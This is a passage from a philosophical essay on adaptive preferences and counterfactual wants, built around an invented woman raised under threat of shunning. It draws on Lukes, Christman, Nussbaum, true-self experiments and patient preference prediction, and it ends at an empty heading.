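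Hanna's interpreter could look for a second community that has the same faith and the same kind of farms, but whose elders gave up shunning a generation ago. Suppose 40% of the women there want further schooling, compared with 10% in Hanna's community. The threat of shunning would then be a plausible cause of the difference, but he should ask why the other elders gave up the practice. If they did so because many of their daughters were already leaving to study, the wish for schooling ended the shunning and wasn't a result of its end.

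### When control loosens or a way out appears

Another kind of evidence is how people behave when those with power over them temporarily lose that power. Lukes takes this idea from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci. Gramsci thought that a subordinate group may profess beliefs borrowed from another group but show a different outlook in its actions at unusual moments. His example is the French Revolution, which violently interrupted the Church's contact with believers and cost it an incalculable number of them. Lukes adds the reactions of Czechs in 1968, when the Communist authorities relaxed their control. Lukes calls such evidence instructive but not conclusive.

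What people do after a pressure lifts can be misleading, because a new pressure may have replaced the old one. Some French people who stopped going to church may have lost their faith or never had much, but others may have been afraid of the revolutionaries. If Hanna enrolled soon after the elders lifted the threat, she probably wanted to study already, but if she stayed at home, her thirty years under the threat could still be the reason.

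Evidence can also come from ordinary times, if people see a way to leave a subordinate position. Lukes discusses the Indian caste system, which some observers think rests on values shared by high and low castes. He cites the sociologist M. N. Srinivas, who found that a low caste could rise within a generation or two by giving up meat and alcohol and adopting the rites of the Brahmins, the priestly caste. People seem to have done this often, although the system officially forbade it. Lukes infers that members of lower castes usually took chances to rise when they saw them.

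A critic could answer that people who climb a hierarchy accept it. Lukes replies that caste is supposed to be hereditary and fixed, so anyone who climbs is departing in practice from what the system teaches. This only partly answers the objection. Srinivas describes a desire to stand higher in the esteem of friends, neighbours and rivals, and a person can have that desire without wanting to abolish ranks. Lukes has better evidence in the mass conversions of Dalits, whom he calls Untouchables, to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which preached equality and offered a hope of escaping caste discrimination. But the conversions show what people wanted after growing up within the caste system, which may differ from what they would have wanted if they had grown up without it.

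For Hanna, a way out might be a correspondence course that nobody else in the community would know about. If she signed up, the interpreter would learn something he couldn't learn by surveying her neighbours. If she didn't, he would have to find out whether she believed the course was secret, since Lukes's argument concerns the opportunities people perceive.

### Who may say what Hanna really wants

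All these methods are open to a charge of paternalism. Anyone who says that power has shaped Hanna's wants risks treating her as deluded, and therefore as less than fully autonomous. The critic of the elders then seems better placed than Hanna to say what is in her interests, and ends up speaking for her while trying to free her.

Lukes sees that his view could appear to give tyrants a "paternalist licence". He answers that B, not A, identifies B's real interests, by choosing under conditions of relative autonomy and independently of A's power, for example through democratic participation. This is close to Geuss's appeal to optimal conditions. Lukes also asks whether it is ethnocentric to assume that victims of injustice would strive for equality if nobody held them back, and answers that evidence can sometimes support the assumption in a particular case.

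His answer limits what the interpreter may claim, because Hanna can correct a prediction of her choice once she is free to choose. But until then someone else is making the prediction, and she may never be free enough to correct it. Another way to avoid paternalism is to hold that only Hanna can say what her interests are, and to count an influence as power only if it is an unwanted intrusion on how she forms and discovers them. The interpreter would then look for signs that an influence was unwelcome, such as the time she hid a book from her aunt. This is more respectful, but the interpreter may find no such signs if the influence began before she could object to it.

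### Daughters of immigrants

Some researchers have found ways to observe how different upbringings affect people living in the same country. In *Culture* (2005; final version 2009), Fernández and Fogli used the 1970 United States census to study 6,774 married women aged 30 to 40 who were born in the United States to fathers from 25 other countries. For each woman, they looked up how many women worked in her father's country in 1950 and how many children women there typically had.

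A woman in Chicago does not face the wages or laws of Lebanon or Mexico. If conditions in her father's country still help to predict how much she works, the most likely explanation is the beliefs about women that her family and neighbours passed on to her. Fernández and Fogli compared women within the same metropolitan area, and allowed for the age and education of each woman and her husband, and for the husband's income. The table gives the differences associated with an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of spread) in each 1950 figure.

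| In the father's country, 1950 | Among the daughters, 1970 | Daughters' average | Standard deviation among daughters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4 percentage points more women in the labour force | 0.82 more hours of work a week | 10.2 hours | 16.3 hours |
| 1.8 more children per woman | 0.40 more children | 3.1 children | 1.8 children |

The share of women who worked in the father's country did not predict how much sons worked. It should have done so if daughters from some countries worked more because their families had better connections or more skills. The country's birth rate, however, did predict how many children the sons had. This pattern fits beliefs about women's roles and family size better than it fits a general economic advantage. The effects were also larger for ethnic groups whose members tended to live in the same neighbourhoods.

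The result about work is less secure than the result about children. In a later paper, also called *Culture*, Gay confirmed the main findings with the original sample but could not reproduce the findings about work in other samples from the same population.

Although the daughters did not choose to move to America, their parents did, and parents who emigrate may not hold the average beliefs of their country. A Mexican couple who left in 1925 might have been more ambitious for their daughters than the neighbours who stayed. The daughters also absorbed American beliefs, which would make any effect of their parents' culture look smaller. A study of this design can therefore provide evidence that upbringing matters, but finding no effect would not show that upbringing makes no difference.

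Fernández and Fogli found that the culture of a husband's family seemed to affect his wife's work even more than the culture of her own family did, so the hours a woman worked may partly reflect what her husband wanted. The differences between ancestries are sizeable, but they are small compared with the variation among individual women. The 0.82 hours is only about a twentieth of the standard deviation among the daughters, and the 0.40 children is a little over a fifth. An interpreter who knew only where a woman's father came from would therefore have a poor idea of how much she worked.

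### Predicting what patients would choose

Medicine has the most direct tests of how well one person can say what another would want. Courts and clinicians often ask relatives for a substituted judgment, so researchers have checked how accurate relatives are. They describe a medical emergency to a patient who can still decide, ask which treatment the patient would want, and separately ask a relative to guess the answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the studies available at the time. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) cites review evidence that relatives and other surrogates get patients' end-of-life wishes wrong in a third or more of cases. It also cites a study in which surrogates were right only a little over half the time about whether the patient would take part in research.

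In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative, the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, values and treatment preferences, and a model would then estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would most likely choose.

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) presented the first proof of concept that used machine learning. They used data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third also used richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted people's answers better than their partners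 did, with up to 70.6% accuracy.

Newer systems are designed to model the individual. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends a personalised predictor that would adapt a large language model to a patient's own writings and other records. It cites a study outside medicine in which a language model supplied with interviews predicted people's attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy, which is close to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, from NUS Medicine, reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype.

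The percentages don't show which of these systems is best, because the tasks differ. If 65% of people want resuscitation, for example, a program that always answers "yes" will be right 65% of the time without using any information about the patient. Personal data also may not help where help is most needed. Marchegiani (2026) presents this problem as a dilemma in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. If a patient wrote clearly about resuscitation, her family can read what she wrote, and if she wrote only about football, a model may have little to work with. But records often fall between these extremes, and a model could find a pattern in thousands of messages that no relative has time to read.

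All of these tests compare a prediction with an answer that a real person gave. Earp and colleagues accept that nobody can do this for the patients for whom prediction matters most. Unconscious patients cannot confirm a prediction, some die without ever being able to, and those who recover may have been changed by the illness. Researchers therefore test predictors on competent people's answers to hypothetical questions, which Earp and colleagues consider the best method available. Wilkinson and colleagues add that people often cannot foresee how they will feel in an unfamiliar situation. If their forecasts are unreliable, using them both to build a model and to test it risks circularity.

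For a man who lost consciousness last week, the gap between the test and its use is fairly small, because his past is the one he actually had and many people like him can say what they would want. The gap is much larger when the question is about a different upbringing. Suppose a model has learned from thousands of adults in Hanna's country and correctly predicts, for nine in ten of them, whether they want further schooling. The interpreter enters Hanna's details, changes "raised on a farm" to "raised in town", and the model's answer changes from no to yes. The 90% accuracy does not apply to this second answer, because the test used only people's actual childhoods. A town childhood would also have affected Hanna's friends, her habits and perhaps her faith, which the interpreter left as they were.

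Wilkinson and colleagues also discuss a *digital life model*, which would simulate how a person's outlook might develop in different futures. It would draw on evidence about how similar people reacted to an event and how they had expected to react. Researchers could test its forecasts by waiting to see what people came to want, but they could not use this test for Hanna's childhood in town.

### What the women who left can tell us

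The people most like Hanna as she would be without the threat of shunning seem to be women who grew up in her community and left. Suppose the interpreter finds that 200 women of about her age grew up there and 40 have left. He interviews those 40, and 32 say they want further schooling or have already had it. Those 32 are 80% of the women he interviewed, but 80% may not be the probability that Hanna would have wanted further schooling too.

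This would probably be far too high, because women who are keen to study have more reason to leave. The following figures, again invented, include facts the interpreter cannot see.

| Without the threat of shunning | Left | Stayed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would want schooling | 32 | 28 | 60 |
| Would not want schooling | 8 | 132 | 140 |
| Share who would want it | 80% | 17.5% | 30% |

Only 30% of the whole group would want schooling, but more than half of those women left, compared with fewer than 6% of the others. The interpreter sees only the first column. Even if the women who left tell him exactly what they would have wanted without the threat, he can conclude only that the share for the whole group lies between 16% (if none of the 160 who stayed would want schooling) and 96% (if all of them would). If he also assumes that the women who left are at least as likely to want schooling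 as those who stayed, the upper limit falls to 80%. The range is still wide, and Hanna is one of the women who stayed.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Some women may have left to marry outsiders and never cared about college, while women who loved books stayed to look after their parents. Interviews in town will also miss any women who tried college, hated it, and went back to the farm.

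Leaving may also have changed what the women want. Paul and Healy describe an experiment in which researchers assign students at random to an economics course, and those who take it become more selfish. The course may have given them new preferences or allowed them to act on preferences they already had. The result fits both explanations, and we can't tell from the students' own accounts which is right. A woman who says after three years in town that she always wanted to study may likewise be remembering correctly, or she may be assuming that she had her present tastes as a child. Which of these is true matters little for what Hanna would have wanted in the other life, but it matters a great deal for any claim that the elders suppressed a wish she already had.

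Better evidence would come from girls who left for reasons unrelated to what they wanted. Suppose a flood twenty years ago destroyed the houses on the community's lower road, and the council moved those families to town permanently. Where a girl's house stood presumably had little to do with her interest in books. If 9 of the 20 girls from the lower road later wanted further schooling, compared with 3 of the 20 from the upper road, then moving to town probably made some difference, though part of the gap could be chance because the groups are so small. The interpreter should treat this as evidence of what tends to follow from moving to town as a child, rather than from growing up on the farm without the threat of shunning, because these girls gained new friends and a nearby college as well as distance from the elders.

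He still has to adjust the figure of 9 in 20 to fit Hanna, who loved her cousin's schoolbooks until she was fourteen. He could ask which of the lower-road girls had loved books before the flood, and might hear of eight, six of whom later wanted to study. But relatives may remember a girl as fond of books because they know she went to college. School reports from before the flood would be better evidence, since the teachers wrote them without knowing which girls would move.

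## Whether a reference history can be free of the interpreter's values

The girls from the lower road could show Hanna's interpreter what tends to happen when a child moves to town. He could not learn from them whether a childhood in town is the right life to compare with hers. Some people think that no evidence could settle this, and that anyone who says what Hanna would have wanted is partly reporting what he himself considers important. The argument has four premises:

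1. Many different histories fit the words "would have wanted".
2. The subject would want different things in different histories.
3. The facts alone do not select one of these histories.
4. If the facts do not select a history, a judgement about what matters does.

If all four are true, a judgement about what matters enters into every claim about what someone would have wanted.

### Testing the premises

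Hardly anyone would deny that many histories fit the words. Conversation often narrows the meaning. If Hanna's sister reads the elders' accounts and says, "She would never have agreed to this," everyone will take her to mean a Hanna who had seen the accounts. A court can narrow it too. The judges in *Saikewicz* did so by imagining a competent man who considered his own incapacity. Neither example counts against the premise, because in both somebody chose a history.

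Different histories do not always lead to different desires. If Hanna has an abscess under a tooth, she presumably wants a dentist to treat it in any life the interpreter is likely to imagine. He can then say what she would want without choosing among those lives, and his values can affect the answer only through which lives he considered. The argument therefore applies only when the histories lead to different desires.

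The facts of Hanna's life do not determine which of the lives she did not lead should be the reference. But the reason for asking is also a fact, and it can narrow the choice a good deal, as it did for the official who needed to know how many school places to build. This still requires the official to judge that accurate forecasts matter, but an elder and a schoolteacher could both accept that judgement while disagreeing about everything else.

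The last premise is the weakest, because people can select a history without judging anything to be important. An interpreter may use the national average out of habit, or because his form offers no other option. But to defend the choice, he has to say why that history is suitable, which requires saying what matters for the question. The argument therefore supports a more cautious conclusion, that when the histories disagree, nobody can *justify* using one of them without a judgement about what matters.

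Once someone has chosen the history, the answer need not be a matter of opinion. Boorse made a similar point with his example of choosing wood for a house. If an elder and a schoolteacher agree to consider a Hanna whose family moved to town when she was ten, both may still be wrong about what that Hanna would want, and school reports from before the flood might help to correct them.

### Evaluative, moral, or the interpreter's own

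As some invented examples show, the argument does not imply that the judgement must be a moral one, or that it must be the interpreter's own, although critics sometimes draw these stronger conclusions.

| Who chooses the history | Reason for choosing it | Is the reason moral? | Whose judgement is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official | It gives the best forecast of enrolment | No | The ministry's |
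| A judge | A statute tells courts to leave out threats | Probably | The legislature's |
| Hanna's sister | Hanna said she wished she knew what she would want without the fear | Not necessarily | Hanna's |
| A schoolteacher | Children ought to meet people who disagree | Yes | The teacher's |

All four people rely on some evaluation, but the official doesn't need a moral view. Even an interpreter who wants to remove coercion needs a moral view at the start only if he defines coercion by what is right. Wertheimer defines it this way, while Zimmerman tries to avoid doing so.

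The judge may think the statute foolish and still apply it. Following it is her own decision, much as Lewis asked whose opinion he could go by if not his own. But a referee also decides to follow the offside rule, and that doesn't make the rule an expression of his personal taste. A more useful test is whether the history would change if someone with different values did the same job. Another judge who applied the statute would also leave out the threats, at least where it is clear what counts as a threat, whereas an elder who replaced the schoolteacher would choose a different childhood for Hanna.

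### The smallest change, the average and the even spread

By that test, a rule for choosing a baseline would be neutral if an elder and a schoolteacher could both follow it and arrive at the same history. One candidate is to change Hanna's actual life as little as possible. But the smallest change is no change, so the interpreter has to add an aim, such as "the smallest change that removes the threat of shunning", and the rule was meant to avoid that choice.

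Even with an agreed aim, there is more than one way to measure a change. Suppose the elders adopted shunning at a single meeting fifty years ago, and twelve people have mentioned it to Hanna in the past year. Cancelling the meeting alters one event but also fifty years of many people's lives, while cancelling the remarks alters twelve events but only one year. Lewis would favour cancelling the remarks because it leaves more of history unchanged, but he was explaining how people ordinarily understand counterfactuals, not looking for a baseline fair to both sides. Cancelling only the remarks also leaves twenty-nine years of the elders' influence in place, so it will probably suit the elders better than the schoolteacher.

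The statistical average seems more promising because both of them can read the same census. They would have to agree on a reference class and ask what is typical rather than what is "normal", a word that mixes the average with the ideal. Even then, the average upbringing depends on what millions of parents and legislators thought was good for children. If most families in the country took their daughters out of school at twelve, a Hanna with a typical upbringing would probably have left at twelve too, and might well have been content to. The interpreter's values would not have affected that answer, which is enough for someone who only wants to keep the interpreter's opinions out. Someone who hoped to discover what Hanna would want for herself, though, would only have replaced the elders' influence with that of a larger group.

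An interpreter who tries to be fair by giving all possible histories equal weight still affects the result by how he divides them up. Suppose he lists two childhoods for Hanna, one on a farm and one in a town, and she wants schooling only after the one in a town. Equal weights give a 50% chance that she would have wanted it. If he then splits "town" into a market town, a large city and a city abroad, three of the four childhoods lead her to want schooling, and the chance rises to 75%, although he has learned nothing new about her.

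Measuring the possibilities instead of listing them leads to the same difficulty. Suppose Hanna's home could have been anywhere within 20 kilometres of a college, and she would have wanted to attend if it had been within 5. If the interpreter spreads the possibilities evenly over distances, the chance that she would have wanted to attend is 5/20, or 25%. If he spreads them evenly over the map, it is (5/20)², or about 6%, because there is more land far from the college than near it. Both spreads are even, and the facts about the college do not favour either. He could instead weight each history by how likely it was, but then he needs to know how children like Hanna usually grow up, which brings him back to the average.

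### Letting the subject decide

The remaining option is to let Hanna decide. The interpreter can describe the life without shunning, the life with accurate information and the life in town, and ask which she would accept as a guide to her wishes. If an elder and a schoolteacher both wrote down her answer, they would write the same thing.

Begon, in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, suggests a further reason to ask a person what she would want in other circumstances. Her answer may be a good guide to her interests even when her choices and apparent satisfaction are not. Hanna may turn down the college every September and say she is content, yet answer without hesitation that she would go if her mother would keep speaking to her.

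But Hanna's opinion of her upbringing is also a product of that upbringing. The philosopher John Christman has spent decades on this problem, as part of a theory of when a desire is a person's own. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, begins from the fact that nobody is self-made and that influences explain all our values. He therefore looks at how the person regards those influences. As quoted by Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, his conditions amount to the following. A person is autonomous relative to a desire if:

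1. She did not resist the way the desire developed when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
2. Her lack of resistance did not come about under the influence of something that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Minimal rationality mostly means having no obvious contradictions among one's beliefs and desires, so it doesn't require Hanna to have good reasons by anyone else's standard. Christman refuses to add such a requirement, because autonomy would then no longer depend on the person's own judgements.

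He revised the conditions in his 2009 book *The Politics of Persons*. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes the new version, which concerns a person's basic values and commitments instead of single desires. She is autonomous with respect to a value if:

1. She has the abilities she needs to form intentions and act on it.
2. She can reflect critically on it and on her other basic motives.
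3. We suppose that she reflects on it at length, in a variety of conditions and in light of an adequate description of how she came to hold it.
4. After that reflection, she would not be alienated from it, meaning that she would not feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life.
5. Nothing distorts the reflection we are imagining.

The versions can give different results. Suppose Hanna fought every step of her training in obedience at fourteen, and at thirty is grateful for it. She does not meet the 1991 conditions, because she noticed the desire to obey developing and resisted it. She may well meet the 2009 conditions, which depend on how she would regard obedience now if she considered its history. The later version also deals better with a woman who would have resisted the way her grandmother drilled her in singing, and still hates it, but loves singing and wants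 to keep it.

An interpreter can use either version to decide whether he needs another history. If Hanna's wish to stay at home passes, he can report it as hers. If it fails, he should look for a history without whatever she would reject. But both versions already require him to answer a counterfactual question, since most people have never reflected at length on where their values came from.

### Someone raised to approve of her upbringing

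Suppose the elders taught Hanna that girls should leave books alone and should thank the people who keep them from reading. At thirty, she reads a full and accurate account of how they taught her this. She says they did it well and that she would do the same for a daughter of her own. She does not resist, is not alienated, and contradicts herself no more than most people.

Christman anticipated cases like this. In a note, he rejects theories on which a desire is autonomous if it fits with the rest of a person's character, because brainwashers could make an entire life coherent. He also criticises the philosopher Robert Young, who held that a desire is autonomous if the person still identifies with it after learning where it came from. Christman replies that fierce enough conditioning could produce this approval too. His own test requires that nothing inhibit or distort the person's reflection,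 so its results depend on what counts as distortion.

On a narrow reading, it includes things like drugs, exhaustion, terror, or a habit of never asking questions. But the elders may have encouraged Hanna to examine her conscience every Sunday, and she may do so calmly and thoroughly. She would then pass on this reading, and the interpreter would report an answer that the elders had in effect chosen.

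On a broad reading, the lesson in gratitude is a distortion because it supplied the standard by which she now judges her upbringing. But every child gets such standards from someone. The schoolteacher's daughter approves of having learned to think for herself, and her parents also taught her to value independent thought. To call only one woman's reflection distorted, we need a view about which standards are sound or which ways of teaching them are acceptable. Counting how often each woman heard her lesson would not be enough, since the teacher may have repeated the lesson in independent thought more often than the elders repeated theirs.

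Christman could accept the narrow reading. According to a review of his 2009 book *The Politics of Persons* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, his account allows an autonomous person to have deep commitments she never questions. For some people, a commitment is so much a part of who they are that it would be unrealistic to demand that they be able to reject it. This is a sensible basis for deciding whether to leave Hanna alone, and many devout people would fail a stricter test.

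Christman also replies to anyone who would rule out certain influences regardless of what the person thinks of them. He says that for any such influence, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants it to form her choices. One example is a woman who enters a convent and asks the abbess to train her out of her old habits. This reply helps much less with Hanna, because we are trying to find out whether her approval is autonomous.

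Quante finds the 2009 conditions too weak for another reason. Christman seems to mean that a person loses autonomy only through deep alienation, which he describes as being unable to present even a minimally settled sense of oneself to others. Most mixed feelings fall well short of that. Hanna might resent the elders on most weekdays, feel thankful on Sundays, and still count as fully autonomous.

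Quante also points out that if the person has not reflected, an onlooker may have to imagine the reflection for her. Suppose the interpreter never raises the subject with Hanna, and decides that a thoughtful woman would surely be appalled to learn how the elders had trained her. He may then present his own opinion as her verdict without realising it. He can reduce this risk by asking her more than once, both at her mother's table and at her sister's flat in town. He still has to decide what to tell her about her upbringing, and Christman's conditions don't specify what counts as "adequately described".

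### How onlookers picture the real person

Psychologists and philosophers have studied how onlookers judge who someone is "deep down". They call this supposed inner core the *true self*, though they need not believe it exists to study how people think about it. Nina Strohminger and colleagues, quoted in The Psychologist, say that belief in hidden, especially authentic parts of the self "borders on the superstitious". If they are right, there is no real Hanna beneath her upbringing whom the interpreter could discover and use to select a history.

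George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe published three experiments in 2014. In the first, 130 people read about individuals who had changed, for example by overcoming alcoholism or becoming alcoholic, and said whether each change came from the person's true self, a "surface self" learned from society, or neither. They chose the true self more often when the change was for the better. In the second, 201 people rated changes in a conservative direction, such as becoming patriotic, and changes in a liberal direction, such as coming to support the environment after denying global warming. Participants tended to attribute changes that matched their own politics to the true self, but the effect was small.

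Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans. Compared with the original results, the effect of good and bad changes was about half as large on one measure and about two-thirds as large on the other, but still considerable. The political effect was much larger. The table shows average agreement, on a nine-point scale, that the person's true self had emerged.

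| Participants | Changes in a liberal direction | Changes in a conservative direction |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |
| 160 independents | 5.75 | 5.64 |

In the third experiment from 2014, participants read about a man whose feelings conflicted with his beliefs. In one version, he felt distaste for homosexuality but believed, on reflection, that it was acceptable. In the other, he desired men but believed that homosexuality was wrong. Liberals tended to say that his belief was part of his true self when he accepted homosexuality, but not when he condemned it, and conservatives tended to say the opposite. If people identified the true self with considered belief, or with feeling, both groups would have given the same answers.

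*Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) used stories from earlier research to examine whether this affects other judgements about people. In the first experiment, 54 students read about Jim. In one version he believes in racial equality but sometimes feels pulled towards discrimination, in the other it is the reverse, and in both he wishes the pull would go away. Students were more willing to say that he really valued equality than discrimination, with averages of 4.41 and 6.63 on a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 9 (strong disagreement). They also saw his true self more in the pull towards equality (4.07 against 5.63). Their ratings of how far his feelings and his beliefs drew him hardly differed between the versions.

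The next experiment is closest to Hanna's situation. The researchers told 161 people about characters who felt good nearly every day and were highly satisfied with their lives. Some characters lived good lives, such as a nurse who helped patients, and others lived bad ones, such as a nurse who poisoned them. Participants rated the good characters happier on a seven-point scale (6.25 against 5.21). They also agreed more strongly that the bad characters felt very differently deep down (5.35 against 3.93), although the stories contained no sign of this. A schoolteacher who thinks the farm is a bad place for a woman may suspect, for that reason alone, that Hanna is unhappy underneath.

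Two further experiments found a similar pattern for weakness of will and, less clearly, for praise and blame. In one, 139 people read about either a hired killer or a robber who went against his own decision. Across the two stories, they saw much more weakness of will when he had decided to stop but killed or stole again (5.73 on a nine-point scale) than when he had decided to carry on but stopped (2.74). In the other, 327 people read about impulsive or deliberate acts, such as smashing a car window or giving a homeless man a jacket. They blamed a person less for a bad act when it was impulsive, but praised a kind act about as much either way. This difference between blame and praise fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

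In the last experiment, Newman and colleagues told some of their 570 participants that a man called John was good to the core, and others that he was evil to the core. Those told he was evil were somewhat more willing to call him happy while living badly. They were only very slightly more willing (by a tenth of a standard deviation) to say that he valued discrimination. Beliefs about the true self seem to affect such judgements, but this is weak evidence that they affect judgements about what a person *values*, which matter most to an interpreter.

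In *Good Selves, True Selves*, Faraci and Shoemaker connect this research with their earlier finding that moral ignorance from a deprived childhood affects praise and blame to different degrees. Calling Hanna's childhood deprived may likewise affect how people see her choices differently depending on whether they like those choices.

All these results describe a tendency, as Newman and colleagues say. Ratings for the two kinds of change overlapped a great deal. In the replication, liberals' average ratings differed by 1.22 points, but the standard deviation for each kind was about 1.4. Independents showed almost no difference. Some stories did not fit the pattern at all. In one, about 59% of the people who read about a boss changing for the worse saw his true self in the change, compared with 44% of those who read about him changing for the better. Lee and Feldman also found that participants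 gave somewhat higher true-self ratings to changes they thought society approved of, so people may be following social norms as well as their own values.

No one asked the participants to set their values aside or follow a written rule, either. The experiments are a good reason to distrust an interpreter who says he can simply see the real Hanna, but they do not establish that a careful interpreter must find his own values in her. He could check himself by imagining the reverse case, in which Hanna grew up among teachers who mocked religion and had felt drawn to the farm since she was fourteen, and asking whether he would be as quick to call that attraction her true self.

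### Using an openly stated standard

If some judgement about what matters is unavoidable, the interpreter can state and defend it. Nussbaum takes this approach to political principles in *Women and Human Development*. She describes Jayamma, who did heavier work than the men at a brick kiln in India for less pay, and did not complain because she thought that was how things were. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met severely malnourished women who had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation. They then protested to the local government and asked for water, electricity and a health visitor.

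Nussbaum rejects two extremes. *Subjective welfarism* gives every existing preference equal standing, so Jayamma's acceptance of her wage would count in favour of keeping it. *Platonism* treats what people want as irrelevant to what is good, so it ignores that the women in Andhra Pradesh would not go back to living as they did before. Nussbaum starts from a list of central capabilities, things that people should be *able* to do or be. She thinks government should secure these capabilities and let people decide whether to use them. She gives desire a limited supporting role and thinks informed desires would agree with much of her list. She also thinks a procedure for correcting preferences will be acceptable only if it contains so many values that it amounts to a theory of the good. The trouble with "distortion" in Christman's test gives her some support.

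An interpreter who followed Nussbaum's list of capabilities could openly choose a history in which Hanna had those capabilities, including education and safety from violence. Critics usually object that this lets outsiders tell women what is good for them. Nussbaum replies that tradition and intimidation have already shaped what the women want, so leaving their preferences alone is not neutral either.

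A harder objection is that the women approve of the programme after it has changed their standards, just as Hanna approves of her upbringing. If her approval proves little, it is not obvious why theirs should prove more. Nussbaum could reply that they have lived both ways, whereas Hanna has lived only one. This is a good answer for clean water, but it is less convincing for ways of life that change a person too much for her to compare them fairly.

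The philosopher Serene Khader also judges preferences by a standard of flourishing, which she wants to keep open enough for people from different cultures to accept and revise. According to Begon, Khader does not rely on procedure alone because doing so would lead us to mistrust preferences that need no public scrutiny. For example, a woman may have given no thought to her wish not to undergo genital cutting, but nobody considers that wish suspect.

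Khader warns against mistaking difference for deprivation. Hanna wears plain clothes, prays before dawn and owns no television. None of this need make her life go badly, though a visitor might see it as evidence of deprivation. Being unable to read her own wage record is a better candidate. The interpreter should therefore be able to say what Hanna lacks and how this harms her, rather than just point out that people in town live differently.

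Khader's difficulty is how much an open standard can settle. A standard limited to what nearly everyone accepts, such as food, health and safety, resembles the value judgements that Lukes thought hardly anyone would dispute, and it does not settle whether Hanna needed more schooling. The elders will probably reject a standard that contains enough to settle that. Khader can accept this as a reason to include them in the discussion, but an interpreter who has to report next week may not be able to wait for the outcome.

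### Whose contentment people doubt

Disabled people report well-being as high as other people's, and sometimes higher. Researchers have called this the "disability paradox" because it surprises non-disabled people. One way to discount these reports is to say that disabled people have adapted to a misfortune. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that people look for this explanation only because they already believe that disability is bad. People don't discount a tall man's satisfaction with his height by saying that he has adapted to it. In Barnes's view, misapplying the model of adaptive preferences can entrench the biases people started with.

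Begon agrees about the danger but argues against giving up the concept, because if we took everyone's satisfaction at face value, we might overlook mistreatment when nobody complained. Barnes can accept this, since she objects to the concept's misuse. A critic of Barnes might argue instead that people get used to almost anything, so contentment is weak evidence about any condition, good or bad. This argument does not assume that disability is bad, but it applies equally to non-disabled people who are glad not to be disabled, and few who make it seem prepared to discount their own contentment.

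Begon's own solution is to ask what a preference is being used as evidence for. Jayamma might judge reliably how well her life is going but not whether the kiln owes her more money. Similarly, an interpreter could take Hanna's word that she is happy on the farm without treating it as evidence that the elders were entitled to her wages.

Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, takes no position on whether the standard examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, but argues that if they are, it cannot be because they are adaptive. Everyday cases support him. Suppose Hanna once hoped to sing for a living, discovered that her voice was ordinary, and came to prefer the village choir. Her preference adapted to her options, and nothing is wrong with it. A preference can also be problematic without being adaptive, as when a rich man who has never had to adapt to anything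 wants to hand his savings to a swindler.

One objection to Dorsey compares two women who have the same information and both prefer to stay at home. One never cared for school, and the other stopped caring when the elders forbade it. Most people would want to know more only about the woman who changed. Dorsey could answer that the elders' order explains this, and that we would not be concerned if she had lost interest because the college moved away. If that is right, an interpreter who imagines a different life for her should give the order as his reason and say what was wrong with it, rather than say that her preference is adaptive. A reader who sees nothing wrong with the order can then reject the reason.

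## What to conclude when reference histories disagree

An interpreter may find several defensible histories in which Hanna wants different things. In the table that introduced her, only the informed Hanna doesn't want schooling, and only the Hanna who faces no threat of shunning still wants to share her wages, so no answer appears in all three histories. Nobody can justify picking one without a judgement about what matters, so an interpreter may look for a rule that combines the histories.

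### What all the histories share

Lewis faced a similar problem with Karl, because several interpretations might fit him equally well, or it might be unclear which group is his kind. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) suggests that we can still talk about what Karl wants by ascribing to him only what all the tied interpretations agree on or, "more daringly", everything that any of them assigns.

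Hanna's histories are different lives rather than rival readings of one life, but we can apply the same options to them. If the interpreter ascribes only the wants common to all three, he can't say whether she would have wanted schooling or what she would have wanted to do with her wages. He can say only that in each life she would have wanted at least one thing she doesn't want now. That is a reason to look further, but it isn't enough for her sister to decide what to do.

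If the interpreter ascribes everything, Hanna both wants schooling and does not want it. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, addresses a similar problem in inconsistent stories. Some Sherlock Holmes stories place Dr Watson's only wound in his shoulder, and others place it in his leg. Lewis accepts both locations as true in the stories, but not the claim that Watson was wounded in both places. The interpreter could likewise accept each statement about Hanna without joining them. But the two statements would still contradict each other, and her sister can't follow both. Lewis also accepted both locations to avoid losing what the author had explicitly written, a reason that doesn't apply to Hanna. The interpreter can remove the contradiction by attaching a history to each answer, but then he is listing the answers rather than combining them.

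The cautious option works better for Hanna's aims than for her choices. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes someone who prefers a rollercoaster at twenty and a vintage steam train at ninety. At both ages, she may want whichever ride gives her more physical pleasure. Similarly, all three Hannas may want to be secure in old age, and the one who still shares her wages may do so only because nobody has told her that the savings don't exist. So before trying any rule, the interpreter should imagine a Hanna who has the information and is also free of the threat, since part of the disagreement may come from correcting one fault at a time. This may not help with schooling. Pettigrew doubts that a constant preference always underlies the change, for example when someone becomes a parent and comes to care about different things.

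### Votes and weights

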